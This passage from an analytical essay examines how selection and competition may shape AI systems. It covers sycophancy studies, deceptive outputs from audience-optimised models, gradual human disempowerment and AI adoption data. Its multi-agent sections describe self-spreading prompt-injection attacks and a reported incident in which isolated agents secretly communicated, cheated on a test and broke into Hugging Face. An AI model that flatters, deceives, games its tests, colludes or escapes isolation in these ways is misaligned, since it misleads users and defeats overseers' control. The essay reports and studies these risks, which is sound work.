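In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. Suppose 100 sequences fit the true rule and only 10 of those fit the narrow guess. A user who thinks the two rules equally likely sees 8, 10, 12. If this sequence were drawn at random from those that fit whichever rule was true, it would be ten times as likely under the narrow guess, so the user's confidence in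 that guess should rise from 50 to 91 percent. A second such example would raise it to 99 percent. But if the chatbot picked the examples to fit the guess, they give the user no evidence about which rule is true.

Only 5.9 percent of people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. The comparison may overstate the difference, because more people dropped out of the random group. A version told to flatter people enthusiastically did no worse than the ordinary one, with 11.8 percent finding the rule. The main damage therefore seems to come from the chatbot's choice of examples. Customers find this harder to notice than gushing praise, so they are less likely to leave because of it.

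### Are chatbots becoming more sycophantic?

If customers rewarded sycophancy, newer models should be more sycophantic, unless developers limited it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment.

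A flat trend is evidence against a runaway race, but it doesn't show that the market has no influence. Chatbots might already have reached the level of flattery customers like best, or customers might favour more while developers try to reduce it. As with Nettle's simulated singers, the trend alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

The measurement may also miss part of what customers see. Researchers usually test models through the developers' programming interface, while the public uses apps, to which companies add instructions and features such as memory. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same personal conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both. The apps were generally more sycophantic. The largest difference was an odds ratio of about 7.6, which would raise a rate of 20 percent to 65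 percent. DeepSeek was an exception. It told both sides of the same conflict that they were in the right 82 percent of the time through the programming interface, but only 43 percent in its app.

Companies compete for the public through their apps, so one would expect extra sycophancy there if they were trying to please customers. Klem and Peters did not test that explanation, however, and DeepSeek's result doesn't fit it. Conlon and Schwardmann included some answers from the ChatGPT app in their comparison, but their trend over time is based on answers from programming interfaces.

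### When the person deceived isn't the customer

A chatbot can mislead people other than its user. When a company uses a language model to write advertisements, for example, the company chooses the model and the public reads the result. El and Zou (2025) tested such cases in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title borrows Scott Alexander's name for destructive competition. They trained models to win over simulated audiences in three settings and measured what else changed.

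| Setting | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, encouragement of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

The harmful content increased even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Their results support one part of the selection argument, that deception can rise along with success with an audience even when nobody asks for it. The percentages are relative, so the near-tripling of disinformation on social media could still leave it uncommon if it was rare to begin with.

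The audiences were simulated, whereas real customers can return goods, complain or sue. The selection also took place during training, as it does when developers optimise a model, and no product gained or lost market share. Even so, the incentive is worse than with a flattering chatbot. A user who gets bad advice may eventually blame the chatbot and leave, but a seller whose model misleads buyers has a reason to keep it until the buyers react. Whether such sellers outgrow honest ones depends on competition among firms.

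### The missing evidence on market share

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether sycophantic chatbots gain customers. Such a test would compare how many users each chatbot keeps with how sycophantic it is, controlling for ability, price and whether the chatbot came preinstalled. Companies have the records to do this. They could also randomly assign users to more and less sycophantic versions of the same chatbot for several months, long enough for some of the bad advice to have consequences.

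Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives a rough idea of what matters to customers. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, without participants knowing which. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it had run on GPT-5.2. The effect of extra sycophancy was negative and just over a quarter as large. If real customers behave similarly, a company gains more by improving its model than by making it more flattering, and a flattering chatbot could succeed for reasons that have little to do with flattery.

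## Competition among firms that rely on AI

A company that lets AI run part of its business has a reason to continue if this makes it faster or cheaper than its rivals, whatever the effect on everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of pressure could cause a catastrophe in which people permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system tries to take it. A version of the argument, *Position* (2025), appeared at a leading machine learning conference.

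### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that companies and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and boycott, and partly because institutions can't work without them. Companies need people as workers and customers. In the US, wages have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Every society so far has depended on people in these ways, so the dependence is easy to overlook.

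AI could remove the economy's need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI becomes better than people at almost all mental work, there may be little other work for them to move to. They would lose their wages and, with them, most of their power as customers. States that live on oil revenue rely less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them, and the same could happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies.

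In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would protect people from another. If the state supports citizens who have lost their jobs, for example, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

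### Selection without selfish AI

"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a selection argument to explain why leaders would allow human involvement to shrink. It argues that decision-makers at every level will face pressure to reduce it, and that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

Firms face several pressures to rely on AI instead of people. Human oversight slows decisions. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software. And once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, so firms have fewer people to hire.

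Lewontin's conditions plausibly hold among these firms. Firms differ in how much they leave to AI, they keep their routines from year to year and copy those of successful rivals, and some grow while others close. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asks, without being selfish or deceptive, as could much of the software in Critch's production web. The argument therefore rests on weaker assumptions than Hendrycks's, which depends on selection giving the AI systems themselves harmful traits.

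Kulveit and colleagues also describe how AI might end one kind of selection. In the past, a culture that badly harmed its members tended to disappear when their community failed. Suppose a government that neglects its citizens saves 2 percent of national income a year but loses 5 percent because its workers are badly educated and uncooperative. It falls behind its neighbours by 3 percent a year. If AI takes over four-fifths of the work, the loss shrinks to 1 percent, and neglect puts the government 1 percent ahead. In the Price equation, the covariance between neglect and growth changes from negative to positive, even though the government behaves as before.

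Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a small example of how culture can spread through machines. In early 2023, it sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the reports entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the character had spread partly because language models reproduce it easily.

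As with Critch's production web, only part of the scenario depends on selection. For example, a government could lose interest in its citizens even if it were the only government in the world. But the claim about displacement matters a great deal, because if it were false, leaders who saw the danger could simply stop.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

An online commentary, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages might disappear but objects that people would still own capital. Competition may push owners to let AI run their businesses unsupervised, but they would have no competitive reason to give up ownership, because collecting the profits doesn't make a business less competitive. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality, with a few owners still in charge, rather than the loss of all human power.

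Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning that wealth may not last through rapid change. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example is better evidence that owners can be replaced than that AI would replace them. Owners also rely on courts and police to enforce their property rights, and these institutions might become less and less accountable to people.

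*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions how strong the selection pressure to "compete viciously" would be. Like Shulman in his reply to Critch, it expects honest AI systems to warn the people in charge, in this case the few dozen who control the leading states and AI companies. It adds that these people could make agreements and punish anyone who broke them, because they deal with one another repeatedly. It guesses that disempowerment of everyone, even though developers have successfully aligned their AI, is one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

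The same commentary then tries to give the most convincing version of the scenario it criticises. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several parts of the world, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. The models don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and using them brings a large commercial advantage. People who worry about this start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others come to believe whatever justifies their own use of the technology. An agreement among hundreds of firms is much harder to reach than one among a few dozen leaders. The disagreement here is largely about which population matters. Selection is weakest among the few actors at the top and stronger among the many businesses below them, but those at the top can usually make rules for the rest.

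Jedlička, who objected that gradual scenarios leave out serious opposition, expects that opposition to come from people who are neither owners nor leaders. His examples include the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. He points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a political bloc to defend it.

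These examples don't show whether resistance would work, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But his argument requires only that people's reactions can change the course of events, which seems right. A strike or a law can make replacing people unprofitable, and so change which firms selection favours.

He also argues that countries will adopt AI at different speeds, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their paper contains a partial answer. If some countries give up AI's economic benefits to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Differences between countries would then supply the variation that selection needs. How much this matters depends on how far a cautious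 country would fall behind, which neither side estimates.

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies such as taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight of important decisions. They expect these to be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it.

### Why rising adoption isn't selection

Surveys show that more firms are using AI, but this isn't by itself evidence of selection, because the same firms may have changed their practices.

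Economists face a similar problem when an industry becomes more productive. They separate the improvement within firms from the shift of business towards better firms, and from the effects of firms opening and closing. The same decomposition works for reliance on AI. Let d be the fraction of decisions that a firm leaves to AI without human review, s the firm's share of the industry, and D the industry average, weighted by those shares. A prime marks a value at the end of the period. The change in the average is

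ΔD = Σ s′(d′ − d) + Σ (s′ − s)(d − D) + Σ s′(d′ − D) − Σ s(d − D)

The first two sums cover surviving firms, the third covers new firms, and the last covers firms that close. Here is an example with three existing firms and one newcomer.

| Firm | Share before | Share after | Left to AI before | Left to AI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Birch | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
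| Cedar (closes) | 20% | none | 0% | none |
| Dogwood (opens) | none | 15% | none | 60% |

The average rises 15 points, from 16 to 31 percent. Of that rise, 3.5 points come from Ash's change of policy, 1.7 from the shift of business from Ash to Birch, 3.2 from Cedar's closure and 6.6 from Dogwood's arrival.

Economists weight the terms differently, but this version matches the Price equation. Ash's change of policy belongs to the transmission term, while the shift towards Birch and the closure of Cedar belong to the selection term. Together these two make up 4.9 of the 15 points. Dogwood is harder to classify because its founders may have copied Birch or started from their own idea.

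### What the adoption figures show

The best figures on AI adoption in the United States come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to answer emails might have said no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the figures from before and after the change don't form a single trend.

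A chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows that, on the old survey question, the share of firms using AI was between 3 and 5 percent in every size group in late 2023 and between 7 and 13 percent by September 2025. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that overall use grew by 68 percent in the last year of that series.

AI use as measured by the new question rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of that increase came after early May, since the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use of between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December to early May.

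Selection can't explain much of this rise. If no firm had opened or changed its policy during those 11 months, about 36 percent of firms without AI would have had to close to produce it, which would have been an economic collapse. Nearly all of the increase must therefore have come from existing firms that started using AI or new firms that used it from the start.

Firms' own plans suggest the same. TechInformed reports on a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compares how many firms expected to use AI with how many were using it six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. Their forecasts were close by late 2025, when just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Managers seem to decide on AI before a competitor has forced them out or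 taken their customers. The paper also found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries, so some may have adopted it out of hope or because it was fashionable.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. In Willison's chart, the latest figure is 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. The 14-point gap shows that larger firms are more likely to use AI, but not that AI made them large, since most big employers were big before chatbots existed. If selection were strong, the gap should widen as AI users outgrew other firms, but it would also widen if large firms adopted AI faster.

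The figures also depend heavily on who is asked and how. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

Adoption rates are seriously limited as a test of the selection argument because they don't show how far firms have handed decisions to AI, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. A firm counts as a user whether its director asks a chatbot to shorten a speech or its AI agents choose suppliers and pay invoices unchecked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised, which would be far more useful than another adoption rate.

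### Do firms that use AI grow faster?

Selection requires that firms using AI grow faster, earn more or survive longer than other firms. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey of small businesses in the United States in which frequent AI users were much more likely to report that they had grown in 2025.

| Use of AI | Revenue grew | Revenue fell |
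|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 68% | 8.7% |
| Occasional | 43% | 9.6% |
| Rare or none | 37% | 21% |

PYMNTS cautions that this doesn't show AI caused the growth. A business with rising sales has more money to spend on software and more work to give it. Better managers may also be quicker to try new tools. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms used AI more, which could be because stronger firms adopt it first or because AI made them more productive.

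Comparing the growth of firms that use AI with that of firms that don't can be misleading if well-run firms are more likely to use it. Suppose half of all firms are well run and grow by 6 percent a year, the other half grow by 2 percent, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80 percent of the well-run firms use AI but only 20 percent of the others do, users will grow by 5.2 percent on average and non-users by 2.8 percent. Someone who looked only at AI use would wrongly conclude that it nearly doubles a firm's growth rate.

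In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, small firms with AI were at least 7 percentage points more likely than those without it to report growth in sales, profits and staff, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. But firms that used two or more technology platforms of any kind were about 10 points more likely to report such growth than firms that used little technology. If ordinary software is about as closely associated with growth as AI is, much of AI's apparent advantage could come from the kind of firm that buys technology.

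AI use could spread through selection even if it did nothing for growth. In the example, well-run firms gain market share and their use of AI spreads with them, so the covariance in the Price equation is positive. Soubki and colleagues saw something similar in their language model, where deference to hints spread along with correct answers. But Kulveit and colleagues claim that a firm that resists AI will lose. The covariance doesn't establish this, because a well-run firm in the example could give up AI and grow just as fast. A law that restricted AI would not hurt such firms, so it would be much easier to keep in force.

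To find out whether AI itself helps, researchers have to compare firms that were growing at the same rate before some of them adopted it, or find firms that got access to it for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. They also need records of firms that closed, because a survey of existing businesses misses both the companies that spent too much on AI and went bankrupt and those that closed because they had no AI. The length of the comparison also matters, because a factory that reorganises its work around AI may lose output at first and gain it back later. Selection over one year might then disfavour adopters that would have outcompeted their rivals over ten.

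Executives' estimates suggest that the effect has been small so far. Yotzov and colleagues found that about nine in ten reported no impact of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and the same proportion reported none on employment. Because these estimates concern what AI changed within each firm, they aren't distorted by better firms adopting AI first, as a raw comparison between firms is. They are still opinions, though, and executives may not notice a gain of one or two percent.

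The same executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that it will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees, by contrast, expect it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

Even if the executives are right, selection among firms would be slow. Suppose that firms using AI hold 69 percent of the market and receive the whole 1.4 percent gain, or about 2 percent each. If their sales grew by that much more than those of other firms, their market share would rise to only 69.4 percent after three years. Firms that decide to adopt AI can change average AI use far more in a few months. The forecast could easily be too low, given how quickly AI has improved, but the advantage would have to be many times larger before resisting AI put an ordinary firm out of business.

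PYMNTS also found signs that customers sometimes reward human work. Twenty-three percent of the small businesses said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the job, and 14 percent said they now earned money fixing AI's output. Such customers could keep some firms that use little AI in business, and might be worth more to those firms as they became rarer. But frequent users of AI estimated that it saved them the equivalent of 16 percent of revenue, mostly on work they would have paid outsiders to do, and that they lost 7 percent of revenue from customers who now used AI instead of their services. If these estimates are roughly right, AI is already moving business between firms, although the firms that lose it may be heavy users of AI themselves.

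The surveys therefore give little support to the claim that competition is already removing firms that hold back. They don't refute the prediction, since Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that can replace people across nearly all mental work. The surveys do show that adoption can become widespread before selection has had much effect, because managers copy one another and act on what they expect. People could lose influence that way too, but the loss would be easier to reverse, since the firms would still exist and their managers could change their minds.

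### When the individual gains and the group loses

Competition between firms might even favour human involvement. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modelled people who learn skills such as writing or design. In their model, heavy reliance on AI helps each person who adopts it but holds back the group. The model compares people who use AI as a *complement*, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, with people who use it as a *substitute*, letting it produce most of the result.

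In each generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but results vary enough that a few surpass their teacher. The next generation copies the best of them, so the group's skill accumulates. AI reduces the typical learner's error but also makes people's work more alike. Both effects are stronger when AI is used as a substitute.

Zhong and colleagues draw each learner's skill from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve suited to modeling the best of several attempts. If the teacher's skill is z, the typical error is α and the spread is β, then the average learner reaches z − α + 0.58β. The best of N learners reaches, on average, z − α + β(ln N + 0.58). A person's payoff is the skill they end up with, and people tend to copy the AI habits of anyone more skilled than they are.

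The next table uses the reductions from one of the paper's comparisons. Complements cut the error by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, and substitutes cut both by half. The starting values, an error of 4 and a spread of 1, are illustrative.

| | No AI | Complement | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Spread | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Average learner, relative to teacher | −3.4 | −2.7 | −1.7 |
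| Best of 1,000 learners, relative to teacher | +3.5 | +3.9 | +1.7 |

Within a mixed group, substitutes do best on average, so their habit spreads. But a group of only substitutes improves by just 1.7 per generation, because few members produce anything unusually good, while a group of complements improves by 3.9. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, each habit started in 10 percent of a population and had to spread from there. The population with complements overtook the one with substitutes after 18 generations.

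They then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began with no AI, one with a few complements and one with a few substitutes. When people had 85 percent of their encounters inside their own group, complements eventually took over everywhere, because people copied members of the more successful group. When everyone mixed freely, substitutes took over before the advantage of variety could build up. With other settings, complements took over only if that share was above 90 percent. So competition between groups can protect human involvement, but only if habits rarely cross from one group to another.

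Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. It also doesn't include firms, though the comparison is natural. At an advertising agency, a copywriter who lets AI write every draft may outperform colleagues, while the agency's campaigns increasingly resemble its competitors'. An agency that kept people writing might have better ideas after some years and win the clients. But staff change jobs, managers imitate rivals, and many firms rent the same few models, so the boundaries between firms are probably too weak for competition between them to protect well against this sameness.

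Boundaries between countries may be stronger, and the differences that Jedlička expects between political systems could help preserve them. Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping organisations distinct and training a variety of specialised models for similar reasons. This conflicts with the usual advice to adopt common rules, because competition can't favour one rule over another if every group follows the same one. Variety would be more useful unless people already knew the right way to use AI, in which case a common rule would be safer.

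The benefit to the group also depends on people being its main source of new ideas. Zhong and colleagues note that better AI, or a larger population of different models, might supply the missing variety. An agency could then replace its writers without its campaigns becoming stale, and competition between agencies would no longer protect the writers' jobs.

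## Large populations of interacting agents

An advertising agency that replaced its writers with AI would probably use agents. Selection has more to act on among agents than among chatbots. A chatbot usually answers one person at a time, while an agent can also spend money, operate other software and exchange messages with other agents, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once.

Agents can also leave instructions for their successors. If a customer-service agent finds that closing complaints unread improves its score and saves this as a tip in a shared file, every agent that later reads the file may pick up the habit. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and Lo and Zhao apply the term to AI systems that inherit what earlier ones learned. In the Price equation, this spread counts as transmission, and the habit could reach every copy within a day without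 any agent outcompeting another.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind consider what happens when such agents trade. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another, and "permeability" to mean how much that economy and the outside world affect each other. They doubt that anyone could seal off such an economy completely and still get any value from it. They also want guardrails in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise.

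Permeability affects selection by changing who decides which agents prosper. If agents sell mainly to other agents, as the companies in Critch's production web do, traits that no human customer would pay for can spread. Fewer failures would spread from a less permeable market to the human economy, but human customers would also have less influence over that market.

### How groups of agents fail

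Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two driverless cars each wait for the other. In conflict, agents with different goals fight when both would gain from a deal. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Selection pressures, like private information and weak security, can lead to any of these failures. Hammond and colleagues define selection broadly enough to include training, which they consider the most obvious pressure on today's leading systems. They think that developers and users replacing one system with another could matter more in future. They distinguish selection from competition, which can exist even if no agent adapts.

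One concern is that competition could favour spite, aggression or deceit, especially if developers judge agents by how they do relative to others. Suppose an agent can either earn 5 points while its rival earns 6, or earn 3 while its rival earns nothing. It should take the 5 points if it is judged by its own score, but the 3 if it is judged by its lead over the rival. Competition can also produce dangerous abilities. In a 2019 experiment, agents that trained by playing hide-and-seek against one another learned to use tools and coordinate.

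Some of the most striking examples in the report involve no selection. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The errors came from copying, since nobody chose among versions. Trading algorithms also contributed to a 2010 crash that wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market in 15 minutes. They did so by reacting to one another, with no time for better variants to spread.

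### Does cooperation last?

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the report's main experiment on selection. Twelve agents running on the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half of them can give some of their units to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own units. Partners never meet again, so an agent has a reason to give only if others will reward it for its reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survives, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for 10 generations.

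Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three runs and failed in two. The agents in the failed runs had begun by giving away 44 and 47 percent of their resources on average, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the successful ones. Small differences at the start may therefore decide whether cooperation survives, though five runs are too few to locate a threshold. With GPT-4o, average wealth declined in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash came in between, and several of its runs improved before cooperation collapsed. (Hammond and colleagues' summary wrongly ranks Gemini last.)

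Letting agents pay to punish others helped groups of Claude agents but made groups of Gemini agents poorer. Gemini agents punished their partners in 14 percent of encounters, while Claude agents did so in less than 0.1 percent.

These results show that the same selection rule can lead to opposite outcomes in different models, but not how much selection contributed to those outcomes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may simply have drifted towards its own habits when it rewrote a strategy, as Nettle's forgetful singers drifted towards simple songs. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it.

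Other experiments also find differences between models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from OpenAI and Google in evolutionary tournaments against classic strategies such as tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. Google's Gemini tended to exploit opponents that cooperated too readily, while OpenAI's models were more forgiving. In one tournament, both companies' models kept their starting numbers, while the number of agents following a simple rule doubled. The rule was to repeat the last move if it had worked and switch otherwise.

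Groups can also inherit rules without copying individuals. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms in plain language and vote for one, which guides everyone's later decisions. The norms that spread in such a group depend partly on what its members can agree on.

### Selection in a simulated market

The cleanest test so far for separating selection from drift is *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026). It gave 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude reworded the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a replacement agent started with the new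 version.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit per token, the word fragment developers use to measure a model's output. In a control condition, the researchers replaced two random agents per round with reworded copies of other random agents, so prompts still varied and copies inherited traits, but success didn't affect which agents were replaced or copied. They ran each condition 10 times.

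| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with prompts that discouraged working things out lasted longer. By the end, some prompts described the agent as "a silent calculator". Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its steps to do this arithmetic correctly. In eight of the 10 runs, every surviving agent descended from the same founder, which never happened in the control.

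In the control, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, about half as much as in the market that fined mistakes. That rise could be chance, but it could also mean Claude tends to add careful instructions when it rewords a prompt. In the market that charged for tokens, selection was strong enough to reverse any such tendency.

This is good evidence for one part of the selection argument. A harmful trait spread even though nobody rewarded it, and the agents couldn't have schemed, because they never learned the rules or received feedback. But the market paid for answers that nobody checked. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents with this trait would be less likely to succeed where customers verify the work. The experiment therefore also supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on what people reward.

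### Imitation in large groups

The 512 simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* selected among agents by copying one another's choice of model and instructions. Some users told their agents to be selfish and others to consider the group. The agents then played three games: one where they could pay into a common fund, one where they could prevent a disaster if they contributed enough in total, and one where they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

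The next table shows the averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0 percent, the worst possible total for the group, to 100 percent, the best possible total.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
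| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups may have done so badly partly because of the rules of the common fund. The game doubles each unit that a player pays in and divides the result equally. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so a player gains nearly twice as much by keeping the unit in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and other users then copy those successful groups.

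Random changes in the simulation favoured neither attitude, so without selection about half the users would have been group-minded on average. The much lower shares in large groups are therefore evidence of selection. But the assistants couldn't communicate or build reputations, both of which help people cooperate, and the simulated users had no brand loyalty and could switch freely. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* presents its results as an indication of risk rather than a forecast.

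### Agents and text that copy themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers' software controlled when copies were made. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) instead describes simple language models that copy themselves. A larger model wrote each one's "genome", and the copies vary and pass on their differences. The simplest version copied itself too well for selection to improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population.

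They also had to design mutations that would change the copier gradually, because ordinary code is difficult to evolve and a careless change can break it. This is somewhat reassuring about programs that mutate blindly, but less so about prompts, since a reworded prompt usually still works. A feral AI system would also have to find computers to run on and keep people from shutting it down, which is far harder than copying a small program in an experiment.

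Instructions can also spread through agents that don't copy themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe attacks in which a malicious prompt makes each agent that reads it pass it on to others. One experiment spread harmful instructions from a single image through a simulated network of up to a million agents. If the number of affected agents doubled in each round, 20 rounds would be enough to reach a million. In these attacks the text multiplies, and the agents are closer to hosts. People wrote the attacks, as they do most computer viruses, so the attacks show that instructions can be copied quickly but not that new ones can evolve.

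### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents acting together outside a simulation is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, after which OpenAI paused some of its training. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 joined the break-in, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

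The group behaved in ways that tests of a single agent would have missed. A few agents assigned work to hundreds of others, and the investigators think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved the same results alone. While the attack was growing, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board joined it, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the rest, which counts against explaining the episode as self-preservation.

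It also resembles Hendrycks's prediction that copies of one model would help one another as close relatives do. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single research model. But his explanation requires helpful variants to have left more copies, and during the incident nobody copied an agent because it had succeeded. There was also little inherited variation to select from, since so many of the agents were identical models. One OpenAI researcher offered a simpler explanation, noting that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so training may have rewarded the habit, but the investigators did not examine how it arose.

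The spread of customs among the agents more closely resembles evolution. One agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently independently, and this time other agents left messages. The custom then spread. About eight hours after the second mailbox appeared, one agent looked at a different, newly created mailbox and copied the idea. Ways of working varied and were inherited, much as they are in human culture, though a few days of records don't show whether the customs that spread were the most useful ones. Redwood Research also warns that AI agents did much of the analysis, made mistakes, and may have portrayed the attackers too charitably.

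### What researchers knew in 2023

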